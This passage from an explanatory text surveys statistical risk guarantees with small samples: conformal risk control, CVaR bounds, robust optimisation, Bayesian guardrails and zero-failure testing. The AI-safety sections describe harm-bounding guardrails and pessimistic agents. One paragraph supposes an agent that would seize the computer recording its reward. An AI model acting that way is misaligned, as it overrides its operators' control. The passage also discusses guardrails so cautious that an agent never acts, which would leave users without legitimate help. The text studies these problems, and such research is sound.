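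2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its average loss exceeds α, and compute a p-value, which limits the chance of seeing calibration results this good if the hypothesis were true.
3. Correct for the number of settings, and keep those whose hypotheses the test rejects.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes is safe, so the user can pick whichever of them performs best. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of settings. With 20 settings, and α and δ at 5%, this raises the number of loss-free cases needed from 59 to 117. The user can avoid needing the extra cases by testing the settings in an order that doesn't depend on the calibration data, such as from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stopping at the first failure. Learn then Test may certify no setting at all, in which case the engineer would have to reinforce every part.

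### The average guarantee against stated confidence

Snell and Griffiths compared the two kinds of guarantee on simulated data, with 10 calibration cases, losses between 0 and 1, and a limit of 0.4 on the average loss. Conformal risk control kept the average loss over 10,000 trials at 0.34, but 21% of the trials produced a system whose true average loss exceeded the limit.

Snell and Griffiths proposed an alternative that accounts for the uncertainty of relying on one calibration. Conformal risk control gives the n observed losses and the maximum B equal weights of 1/(n + 1). The true weights are unknown because they depend on how much of the population lies between one observed loss and the next. Their method draws the weights at random many times and chooses the smallest λ at which the weighted loss is within the limit in 95% of the draws. Only 0.11% of the trials then exceeded the limit,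 although the method allowed 5%. It was more cautious than necessary, with an average loss of 0.18 where 0.4 was acceptable.

The second experiment used 1,000 calibration images from MS-COCO, a set of photographs that each show several kinds of object. The loss was the share of objects in a photograph that the system left out.

| Method | Calibrations that exceeded the limit | Average number of labels per photograph |
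|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.8% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths, 95% confidence | 5.1% | 3.04 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, 95% confidence | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Risk-controlling prediction sets were the most cautious partly because this experiment used a Hoeffding bound. The 43.8% isn't necessarily more harmful than the 21% from the simulation, because harm also depends on how far the loss exceeds the limit. A method that aims for an average exactly at the limit will exceed it about half the time, but the excess is small with many calibration cases and can be large with 10. On the same dataset, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated conformal risk control on 4,000 images with a limit of 10%, and the loss had a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points.

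A developer who calibrates a system once and uses it many times should therefore ask for a guarantee with stated confidence. Every later case uses the same margin, so an unlucky calibration affects them all, and good calibrations elsewhere don't make up for it. Snell and Griffiths quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes's remark that an astronaut leaving for Mars wants to know the chance that their own vehicle will last, not the average life of an imaginary fleet. Kladny and colleagues note that their criticism doesn't generally apply to Learn then Test or risk-controlling prediction sets, which offer guarantees with stated confidence.

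The guarantee on average is enough for a bound that someone uses once, such as the engineer's bound on one further part, because a single probability then covers chance in both the calibration data and the new part. It can also suit a manufacturer whose model is used by 500 hospitals, each of which calibrates it on 10 of its own patients. Average coverage across the hospitals would be about 91%, but around 100 of them would have coverage below 85%, and their patients would have no way to tell.

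## How can the average of the worst losses be bounded?

With 95% confidence, at least 90% of future losses will not exceed the largest of 29 observed losses, whatever the distribution. Here, the CVaR at 10% is the average of the worst 10% of losses, so the decision maker needs an upper bound on it. No number of cases can give a similar bound on this average unless the decision maker assumes something about how large losses can get.

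### What a sample cannot show

Suppose the 50 cases in a sample have losses between 0 and 0.3, but one case in 1,000 in the wider population is a disaster with a loss of M. A sample of 50 would contain no disaster 95% of the time, so the data would usually look the same whether or not disasters were possible. The disasters hardly affect the VaR, which moves from the 90th percentile of the ordinary losses to about the 90.1st. But they make up a hundredth of the worst 10% of cases, so they contribute M/100 to the CVaR, which has no upper bound unless M does.

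Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no statistical method can avoid this problem for the ordinary average, which is the CVaR at 100%. Their result applies to any family of distributions that includes every possible average and every mixture of two members. If a method always gives a finite upper bound for even one member of the family, then for other members the chance that its bound is correct can be arbitrarily close to zero. As with the disaster above, an extreme outcome can be rare enough to be missing from most samples and still move the average to any value. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, derives the result about bounds from Bahadur and Savage's first theorem, by which a sample cannot reliably distinguish one possible average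 from another. The result also covers methods that decide during sampling how many cases to collect.

Knowing that the variance is finite isn't enough to bound the average of the worst losses, because a disaster can always be rarer and larger. The decision maker needs a number, such as the worst possible loss or a cap on the average squared loss. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) bounds VaR without any assumption about the tail, but for CVaR it assumes that large losses become rare at least exponentially fast.

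### A band around the observed distribution

If the decision maker knows the worst possible loss b, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, provide a bound that requires no other assumption about the distribution. It takes four steps:

1. For each value x, find the share of the n observed losses that are at or below x. Plotted against x, these shares form a rising curve.
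2. Lower the whole curve by ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). By a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the true curve lies on or above the lowered one everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The lowered curve reaches only 1 − ε, which leaves a share ε of cases unexplained. Assume that all of them have the loss b.
4. Compute the CVaR of the resulting distribution.

These steps take a share ε of the probability away from the smallest losses and move it to b. No distribution inside the band has a worse tail. The worst α share of cases now consists of a share ε at b and the highest α − ε of the observed losses. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, write the bound in this form:

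CVaR(α) ≤ (ε/α) × b + (1 − ε/α) × (average of the worst α − ε share of observed losses)

If ε is at least α, the whole tail sits at b, and the bound is simply b.

This example uses losses between 0 and 1, the worst 10% of cases and 95% confidence. With 50 samples, ε is √(2.996/100) = 0.173. This is larger than the 10% tail, so the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible loss. With 150 samples, ε is 0.0999 and the bound is only just below 1. The table assumes that the worst tenth of the observed losses are all exactly 0.3.

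| Samples | ε | Bound from the band | Bound from the largest loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.173 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The last column comes from a simpler argument. With 95% confidence, the share of cases worse than the largest observed loss is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 5.8% for 50 samples. If these cases all have a loss of 1 and the other 4.2% of cases in the worst 10% have the largest observed loss, 0.3, the bound is 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.71. This bound becomes informative at 29 samples. The band needs 150 because it has the same width everywhere, even though a sample locates the extremes of a distribution more precisely than its middle.

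The simpler bound does badly if one observed loss is much larger than the rest. If a single loss among 1,000 were 0.9, the simpler bound would rise from 0.32 to 0.90, while the bound from the band would rise only from 0.57 to 0.58. The decision maker has to choose one of the two bounds before seeing the data, because picking the lower one afterwards would weaken the guarantee.

The band also works poorly for very small tails. The number of samples it needs to give a bound below the largest possible loss grows with 1/α², and reaches about 15,000 for the worst 1%. An older bound, from Brown (2007), adds (b − a)√(5 ln(3/δ) / αn) to the observed CVaR, where a is the smallest possible loss. With 10,000 samples and an observed CVaR of 0.3 for the worst 1%, Brown's bound is 0.75, while the band still gives 1. With 1,000 samples and the same observed CVaR for the worst 10%, the band is tighter, at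 0.57 compared with 0.75 for Brown's bound.

All of these bounds depend on b, the worst possible loss. If b were 10 instead of 1, the band would give a bound of 4.1 instead of 0.57 from the same 1,000 observed losses. The published version of Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper stated that their upper bound did not depend on b, which Bahadur and Savage's result rules out. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, stating that the bound does not depend on the smallest possible loss. The engineer can supply b because a break costs a fixed 99 thousand dollars. A company that could face lawsuits over a break may be unable to.

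### Assumptions about the tail

If there is no worst possible loss, a decision maker can instead assume something about how quickly large losses become rare. The strongest assumption is that the shape of the loss distribution is known. If losses are normally distributed, the CVaR at 10% is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. With 50 samples, the sample mean plus about 2.19 sample standard deviations is an upper bound with 95% confidence. This bound is tight, while the band gave no useful bound with 50 samples, but only because the decision maker assumed the shape of the tail instead of observing it.

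A weaker assumption is that the tail is light, meaning that the chance of a loss above x falls at least exponentially as x grows. Under this assumption, Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019) proved in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* that the error of the ordinary estimate, the average of the worst observed losses, shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tests. Their formula contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so an engineer can use it to work out how fast the error falls as tests accumulate, but not how large it is after 50 tests.

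Some losses, such as those from financial crashes, have heavier tails. A single extreme case can then dominate the average. For these, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the average of |loss|^p is below a known number u, for some p between 1 and 2. Their estimator discards the ith observation if it exceeds

(u × i / ln(1/δ))^(1/p)

Suppose p is 2, u is 1 and δ is 5%. The cutoff is 1.8 for the 10th observation and 5.8 for the 100th, so the estimator would discard a loss of 5 if it came 10th but keep it if it came 100th. Discarding extreme losses makes the estimate steadier but biases it downward, which is dangerous when the estimate is used to bound losses. With little data, the decision maker has to add a margin for that bias, and the margin depends on u.

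Like the worst possible loss b, the assumed bound u limits the CVaR before anyone collects data. The average of the worst α share of losses can't exceed (u/α)^(1/p), which is 3.16 in this example.

The error of the truncated estimate shrinks as n^(−(p−1)/p), so extra data reduces it more slowly when the tails are heavier (smaller p). Halving the error takes 4 times as many samples if p is 2, 8 times if p is 1.5, and 64 times if p is 1.2. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues proved in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) that no method of choosing the option with the lowest CVaR can beat this rate without stronger assumptions. If successive losses are dependent but the dependence fades quickly, n observations are about as informative as n/ln n independent ones.

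Their result for k options limits the extra CVaR from choosing on the basis of data to

(4/α) × M^(1/p) × (ln(4k/δ) / n)^((p−1)/p)

where M plays the role of u. For two options, with M at 1, p at 2 and the worst 10% of cases, this formula gives less than the 3.16 that the assumption already implies only above 812 samples. With scarce data, such a guarantee adds nothing to the assumption behind it.

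Mulumudi and colleagues also studied data with some corrupted observations. They split the sample into blocks, cap the extreme losses in each, and take the median across blocks, so a few bad blocks cannot move the result far. Some error remains however large the sample is. If p is 2, this error grows with the square root of the corrupted share, so cutting corruption from 4% to 1% only halves it. They say the method is impractical for models with many parameters.

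Even with clean data, a choice based on CVaR can be fragile. In one constructed example with a heavy-tailed distribution, one of two options truly has the lower CVaR, but changing a single observation can reverse the choice. For p = 1.5, the chance of drawing such a fragile dataset falls only slightly faster than 1/√n. This is a worst-case construction, so it doesn't show how often real decisions are this fragile. The choice is fragile partly because the data must also locate the threshold where the worst cases begin. If few losses lie near that threshold, a tiny change in the distribution can move it a long way, as happened to option A's VaR at the 10% level.

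### Choosing a setting that keeps CVaR below a limit

Often a decision maker doesn't need to know the CVaR of a fixed system, but wants to adjust the system until its CVaR is acceptable. Conformal risk control does this for the average loss, by assuming that the next case will have the worst possible loss. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended it to CVaR with a standard identity:

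CVaR(α) = the minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) × average of max(loss − t, 0) ]

CVaR is the minimum over t of the average of t + max(loss − t, 0)/α, so any fixed t gives a value at or above CVaR. Yeh and colleagues therefore choose t on separate data, replace each loss with this expression, and apply conformal risk control to the average of the new losses. The method then doesn't have to use the calibration cases to estimate where the tail begins.

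Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the limit on the CVaR at 10% is 0.3, and no calibration case shows any loss. With t = 0, dividing the largest possible new loss by 10% gives 10, so the rule requires 10/(n + 1) ≤ 0.3, or at least 33 cases. Certifying the same limit with 95% confidence takes 99 cases using the argument from the largest loss and 1,665 using the band. The rule requires fewer cases because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

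Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next day's prices, an optimiser plans when to charge and discharge, and a setting between 0 and 1 scales the whole plan down. The tests set limits of 2, 5 and 10 on the CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of days. The average CVaR stayed below the limit every time. With a limit of 5 on the worst 5% of days, it averaged 4.0.

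The score for average performance, which combines profit with battery wear and flexibility, fell from 21.3 to 4.5 when the limit of 5 applied to the worst 1% of days instead of the worst 10%. Including the risk limit in the network's training recovered some of this drop, improving the score by 7% to 23% over adding the limit afterwards.

The guarantee in this experiment assumes that the loss at full scale can never exceed 100. Yeh and colleagues chose that number because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded it. By Bahadur and Savage's argument, the data cannot establish such a limit, so the experiment shows good performance on similar days but does not show protection against an unprecedented price spike.

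### Toxic output from language models

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies tail-risk control to language model output. An automatic scorer rates the toxicity of each candidate response, and the system may return only responses that score below a cutoff. If none does, it declines to answer. The loss for a prompt is the highest human toxicity rating among the responses that pass. Chen and colleagues raise the cutoff as long as an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of this loss stays within the limit.

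They drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection made to provoke toxic text, and generated 40 responses to each with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Human ratings are expensive, so ratings from the toxicity classifier Detoxify stood in for them. The automatic scorers were copies of Detoxify retrained on skewed data, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the stand-in ratings. They set the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with limits from 0.15 to 0.35 on the average of the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of losses.

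They compared three upper bounds. One used the same kind of band as Thomas and Learned-Miller, and another the Berk–Jones band, which is narrower near the extremes. Their own bound adds a margin to the observed CVaR, based on a normal approximation to its error. All three kept the CVaR within the limit on the test prompts. Their bound came closest to the limit and needed the fewest generated responses per answer, and its advantage grew as the tail got smaller. Better agreement between the automatic scorer and the ratings also reduced the number of responses needed.

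The experiment used about 6,000 calibration prompts, so the worst 10% contained about 600. Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem for the normal approximation holds only in the limit of infinitely many prompts. This difference matters when data are scarce. Suppose 2% of prompts lead to a loss of 1 and the rest to 0, so the true CVaR at 10% is 0.2. A sample of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of containing no losses. The observed CVaR and its estimated error are then both 0, so the approximate upper bound is also 0. A bound with a nominal error rate of 5% therefore fails at least 36% of the time. The bound from the largest loss gives 0.58 for the same sample.

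The guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement for systems that receive feedback after every decision. After each round, the system computes t + max(loss − t, 0)/α, becomes more cautious if the result is above the limit and less cautious if it is below, and then updates t. The average of the worst losses over T rounds exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the losses, as long as they stay within a known range. Similar methods for the average loss exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as 1/T.

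The constants in the proof are large. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.3 and the average is taken over the worst 10% of rounds, the guarantee falls below the trivial value of 1 only after more than 2,000 rounds.

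## What if the assumed distribution or prior is wrong?

The engineer's CVaR of −57 depends almost entirely on the assumption of a bell curve, which eight tests cannot confirm. A decision maker who doubts the assumed distribution can consider every distribution that is plausible given the data and plan for the worst of them.

### The worst plausible distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation does this in four steps:

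1. Estimate the distribution of outcomes from the data, for example by the share of cases with each outcome.
2. Form an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions that the data have not ruled out. Usually these are all the distributions within a chosen distance, the radius, of the estimate.
3. For each action, find the lowest average utility under any distribution in the set.
4. Take the action for which this lowest average is highest.

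This rule uses the worst distribution and averages over its outcomes, whereas the max-min rule for prediction sets uses the worst outcome.

Simeone briefly proves that the method limits out-of-sample disappointment, the chance that a decision turns out worse than predicted. If the set of distributions contains the true one, the action's true average utility cannot be below the minimum over the set, which is the predicted value. If sets built this way contain the true distribution for 95% of samples, the prediction is therefore too high for at most 5% of samples. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) also starts by assuming that the true distribution lies in the set.

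Suppose a new machine failed once in 20 trials. A successful run earns $1,000 and a failed run costs $3,000, so a run earns an average of $1,000 − $4,000p, where p is the failure rate. At the observed rate of 5%, that is $800.

An exact calculation finds the failure rate at which one failure or none in 20 trials would happen just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.05

The solution, 21.6%, is an upper bound with 95% confidence.

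An ambiguity set needs a measure of distance. For an observed rate f and a possible rate p, the relative entropy is

D = f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))

The observed results are e^(−nD) times as probable under p as under f, where n is the number of trials. With 20 trials, setting e^(−20r) = 0.05 gives a radius r of 0.150. The set then contains every rate under which the results are at least one-twentieth as probable as they are under 5%. The highest such rate is 25.5%.

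| Method | Highest failure rate | Value of a run at that rate, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 5% | +0.80 |
| Exact binomial bound, 95% confidence | 21.6% | +0.14 |
| Relative-entropy set, radius 0.150 | 25.5% | −0.02 |
| Total-variation set, 95% confidence | 38.1% | −0.52 |

The owner would run the machine under the exact bound and stop it under the relative-entropy set. That set is more cautious than it needs to be, because at a true rate of 25.5%, one failure or none would occur in only 2.2% of samples rather than 5%. The last row uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Simeone's formula, which works for any number of outcomes, gives a radius of 0.331 here, so the set reaches from 5% up to 38.1%.

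### Choosing the distance

Relative entropy is not symmetric, and much earlier work measured it in the opposite direction. Van Parys and colleagues point out that the reversed set excludes every distribution that gives a positive probability to an outcome missing from the data. If the machine had never failed in 20 trials, the reversed set would contain only a failure rate of zero, whatever its radius, while the set in the table would allow rates up to 13.9%.

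Relative entropy also doesn't account for how far apart outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, so shifting 5% of parts by 200 MPa gives a distance of 10 MPa. A Wasserstein set with that radius around the engineer's eight results includes distributions with weaker parts than any the engineer tested, but excludes those in which many parts are much weaker.

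CVaR is itself a worst case over an ambiguity set. Simeone notes that at level α it is the lowest average utility over all distributions that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. With α at 5%, the engineer's 2.9% chance of a break can rise twentyfold to 58%, which gives an average of 0.58 × (−99) + 0.42 × 1 = −57, the same as before. Unlike a set built to cover sampling error, this set doesn't shrink as data accumulate, because it reflects the engineer's attitude to risk.

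### What "asymptotically optimal" leaves open

Van Parys and colleagues studied rules that predict cost as a continuous function of the observed shares. They required the chance of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rT) as the number of tests T grows, whatever the true distribution. They proved that, among all rules meeting this requirement, the worst case over the relative-entropy set with radius r gives the lowest predicted cost on every dataset.

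The comparison concerns only the exponential rate. A rule with a chance of disappointment of e^(−rT) counts as no better than one with 400 times that chance, because the factor of 400 stops mattering once T is large. With 20 tests it matters a great deal. Their guarantee for a finite number of tests is

chance of disappointment ≤ (T + 1)^d × e^(−rT)

where d is the number of possible outcomes. For the machine, this is 21² × 0.05, or about 22, which says nothing about a probability. With the same radius, the formula gives 5% only after 79 trials. To get 5% from 20 trials, the owner would have to triple the radius, which would raise the highest failure rate to 48%. With ten possible outcomes instead of two, the factor in front would be about 17 trillion.

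For two outcomes, Chernoff's inequality removes the factor, so the 25.5% bound holds with 95% confidence. But the exact bound of 21.6% also holds, so the relative-entropy set is more conservative than necessary at this sample size. The gap narrows with more data. With 10 failures in 200 trials and the same radius, the relative-entropy bound is still 25.5%, while the exact bound for the same reliability is 24.7%.

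### Using everything the engineer knows

A radius around the data is only one way to describe what is still possible. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, start from whatever the engineer knows, including physical laws, past tests and expert judgement. They consider every scenario consistent with that information. A scenario consists of a distribution for the inputs and a function that turns inputs into results. Over all scenarios, they compute the lowest and highest probability of failure and compare them with the largest acceptable probability:

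- If the highest is acceptable, the system is safe even in the worst case, and the engineer certifies it.
- If the lowest is unacceptable, the system is unsafe even in the best case.
- If the acceptable probability lies between them, the information cannot settle the question.

The engineer's part shows how much each assumption contributes. Suppose the average of 1000 MPa and the standard deviation of 125 MPa were known exactly. Standard inequalities then give the highest possible chance of a break below 700 MPa:

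| Assumption about the strengths | Highest chance of a break |
|---|---|
| Only the average and standard deviation | 14.8% |
| Also symmetric | 8.7% |
| Also with a single peak | 3.9% |
| Normal distribution | 0.8% |

Approval is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1%. In the first three rows, the lowest possible chance is zero or close to it, so the engineer cannot decide. Only assuming the full bell curve justifies approval, and the tests provide the least evidence about that assumption.

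Owhadi and colleagues bounded the probability that a steel ball 1.8 millimetres wide fails to make a hole in a steel plate. They assumed ranges for the plate's thickness and the angle and speed of impact, that these three inputs are independent, and that the average hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. Given these assumptions and a limit on how much each input can change the hole's size, a standard inequality shows that the probability of failure is at most 66.4%. The best possible bound from the same information is 43.7%. Using a formula for the hole's size lowers it to 37.9%, but the formula was fitted to 56 experiments, and this figure treats it as exact.

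In the 37.9% worst case, 62.1% of plates have the minimum thickness and 37.9% have the maximum, and every ball hits straight on at a speed that just fails to pierce the thickest plates. Narrowing the range of thicknesses should therefore lower the bound, but reducing the maximum angle would not.

### Keeping only the models that fit

A worst case over every physically possible model makes little use of the data. *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th Kind* (Bajgiran, Batlle and colleagues, 2022) limits the worst case to models that fit the data well enough. (The three older kinds are the plain worst case, the Bayesian average, and a game in which an opponent picks the true model before anyone sees the data.) The method computes each model's relative likelihood, which is the probability the model gives the data divided by the highest probability any model gives them. It discards models whose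 relative likelihood is below a threshold and takes the worst case over the rest.

For a single unknown number, the best estimate is the midpoint of the remaining range, and the margin of error is half the range's width. With one failure in 20 trials, a threshold of 0.05 keeps the failure rates under which the data are at least a twentieth as probable as under the best fit. These rates run from 0.1% to 25.5%, so the estimate is 12.8%, plus or minus 12.7 points. The relative-entropy set contains the same rates, so its upper end is the same. A threshold near 1 gives an estimate of 5% with almost no margin, and a threshold near 0 gives 50%, plus or minus 50 points.

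Bajgiran and colleagues choose the largest threshold that keeps the true value in the range with the required confidence, whatever that value is. A common large-sample approximation sets the threshold at about 0.15 for 95% confidence. The machine's 20 trials are too few for this approximation, which gives a range ending at 20.2% when the exact bound is 21.6%.

### Why small changes to a prior can matter

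A Bayesian can avoid worst-case analysis by averaging over a prior. With ten trials of options A and B, the prior mattered as much as the data, but the priors compared were very different.

Much smaller changes can also reverse an answer. Bayesian updating multiplies each theory's prior weight by the probability of the data under that theory. Under a bell curve, any exact list of measurements has a tiny probability. For the engineer's eight strengths, recorded to the nearest MPa, it was about 1 in 3 × 10²¹ even under the best-fitting curve. If we added a theory under which those eight numbers were certain and the next part will break, a prior weight of only 1 in 10¹⁸ would be enough for it to end up with more than 99.9% of the weight. The estimated chance of a break would then jump from about 3% to nearly 100%.

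The example shows that two almost identical priors can give completely different posteriors, though it does not describe an honest analysis, because nobody could write down that theory before seeing the results. A change to the prior matters when its weight is comparable to the probability the original prior gave the data. Bajgiran and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the rarity of the data, and allow only priors confined to models that pass their test of fit. Conservative Bayesian inference, which the next section covers, takes the worst case over all priors that match a few stated beliefs.

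### The most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that an AI system's next action causes harm. It assumes that one of the possible theories of the world is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' predictions can understate the danger if the correct theory is outweighed by the others. Using the highest predicted probability of harm is safe, but then any theory, however implausible, could block an action. The paper's compromise is to use the highest prediction among theories with enough posterior weight, meaning weight after updating on the data.

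To form the set of plausible theories, rank them by posterior weight. Keep each theory with at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The key proposition is:

If α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

at every time step and for every action.

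The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, which new data never increase on average. By a standard argument, the chance that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its prior weight. That amount is more than α, and no combined weight exceeds 1, so in that case the true theory is always in the set.

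Suppose the machine's owner considers three theories:

| Failure rate under the theory | Prior weight | Weight after one failure in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 7.1% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.02% |

For the bound to hold with 95% confidence whichever theory is true, α must be below 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%. With α at 0.4%, the set contains the first two theories, so the bound is 20%, whereas the posterior average is 6.1%. Before any trials, the set contains all three theories and the bound is 40%. The guarantee therefore holds however little data there is. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent observations that needs no α, but it holds only after some unknown number of observations.

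The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list. If the machine's real failure rate were 25%, the bound of 20% would be too low, and further trials would not correct it, because the 20% theory would fit them best. The prior also affects α. Each time the number of equally weighted theories doubles, α has to halve, which can let less plausible theories into the set.

### The exploding bandit

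Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions at each of up to 25 steps. Ten yes-or-no features describe each action, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The agent knows the features and starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. The game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of the best action in a typical game, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a limit C, and the game ends if it blocks all ten.

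Each guardrail was tested in 10,000 games. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail using the ordinary posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the other way round.

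This is partly because the theory requires a very small α. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence needs α below 0.005%, and above about 0.1% the proposition guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore applies only when α is so cautious that the agent could do almost nothing. For actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, large values of α usually gave estimates that were too low. The limit C also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at C = 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk lead to at least one explosion 93% of the time.

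### When the worst case is too pessimistic to use

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the proposition does not limit how often such theories block an agent. An earlier design had the same problem. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) describes an agent, developed with Marcus Hutter, that plans for the worst of its most probable world models and can hand control to a human mentor. michaelcohen conceded that an agent pessimistic enough to be trusted might never become much better than people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the agent might always defer to the mentor and so be useless.

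michaelcohen's reply is that moderate pessimism may be enough for the most important cases. Suppose an agent has two theories of its reward: it depends on whether the operators are satisfied, or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believed only in the keys would have reason to seize the computer. A pessimistic agent that still finds both theories plausible would not, because seizing the computer would displease the operators. This requires only that the theory about the operators remains in the set. It is an intuitive argument, and he offers no proof that moderate pessimism is enough.

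Another option is to build better ambiguity sets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) attributes excessive caution to sets that contain distributions inconsistent with the data, such as those from simplified Wasserstein methods. It proposes including only distributions that a generative model can produce. This makes the worst case more realistic, but a generative model trained on few examples may miss the rare outcomes that the set is meant to cover.

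The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximises its ordinary Bayesian average reward rather than its worst case over world models. Its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, although true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects 0.9 from carrying on as usual. It will reject a new scheme that would otherwise yield 1 if it thinks the scheme has more than about a 0.1% chance of leading to −100 for good. Once the agent is used to high rewards, its possible gain from trying something new is small compared with the loss it thinks possible. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

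Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or beats its best mentor's at almost all times, even though random handovers become rare. The chance of starting one is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. They also proved that the agent itself is never the first to cause any kind of event that a short program can recognise, as long as the program always gives an answer. This rules out simple kinds of disaster that no mentor would cause. But the agent's caution comes from a prior that no computer can calculate exactly, and the proofs assume that this prior includes the true environment. An approximation that gave too little weight to −L in unfamiliar situations would be less cautious.

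Proposed guardrails have also used both worst-case and average estimates of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed blocking an action if the probability of harm is too high, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian average. The system withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from giving it are too far above the odds from staying silent. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger, because that would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

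Using the Bayesian average prevents the most alarming theory from blocking an action on its own, but it also gives up the protection that the 2024 bound offered when data are scarce. The 2026 guarantee is relative to the Bayesian average, not to the truth, so it does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Whether there are enough data for the average to reflect a hazard remains an open question.

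## What can tests with no failures say about rare disasters?

When a system has passed every test so far, its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may still be high enough to matter. A short calculation shows how high, without a prior or a model of the system. If each trial fails independently with probability p, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. As with the machine that failed once in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which so good a record would have only a 5% chance:

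(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If none of the engineer's eight specimens broke below 700 MPa, this bound would put the share of weaker parts at no more than 31%. Approval becomes worthwhile when the bound falls below 1%, which would take 299 specimens, the same number that the handbook's 99% bound requires.

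Even a good system may fail during testing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it needs a true rate of about one in 58 million. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials instead of three million to support the same one-in-a-million bound.

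### Adding what the assessor already knows

For cars, this kind of test requires an impractical amount of driving. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, it would take 275 million miles without a fatal event to establish with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as those drivers. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published this figure in a widely cited study.

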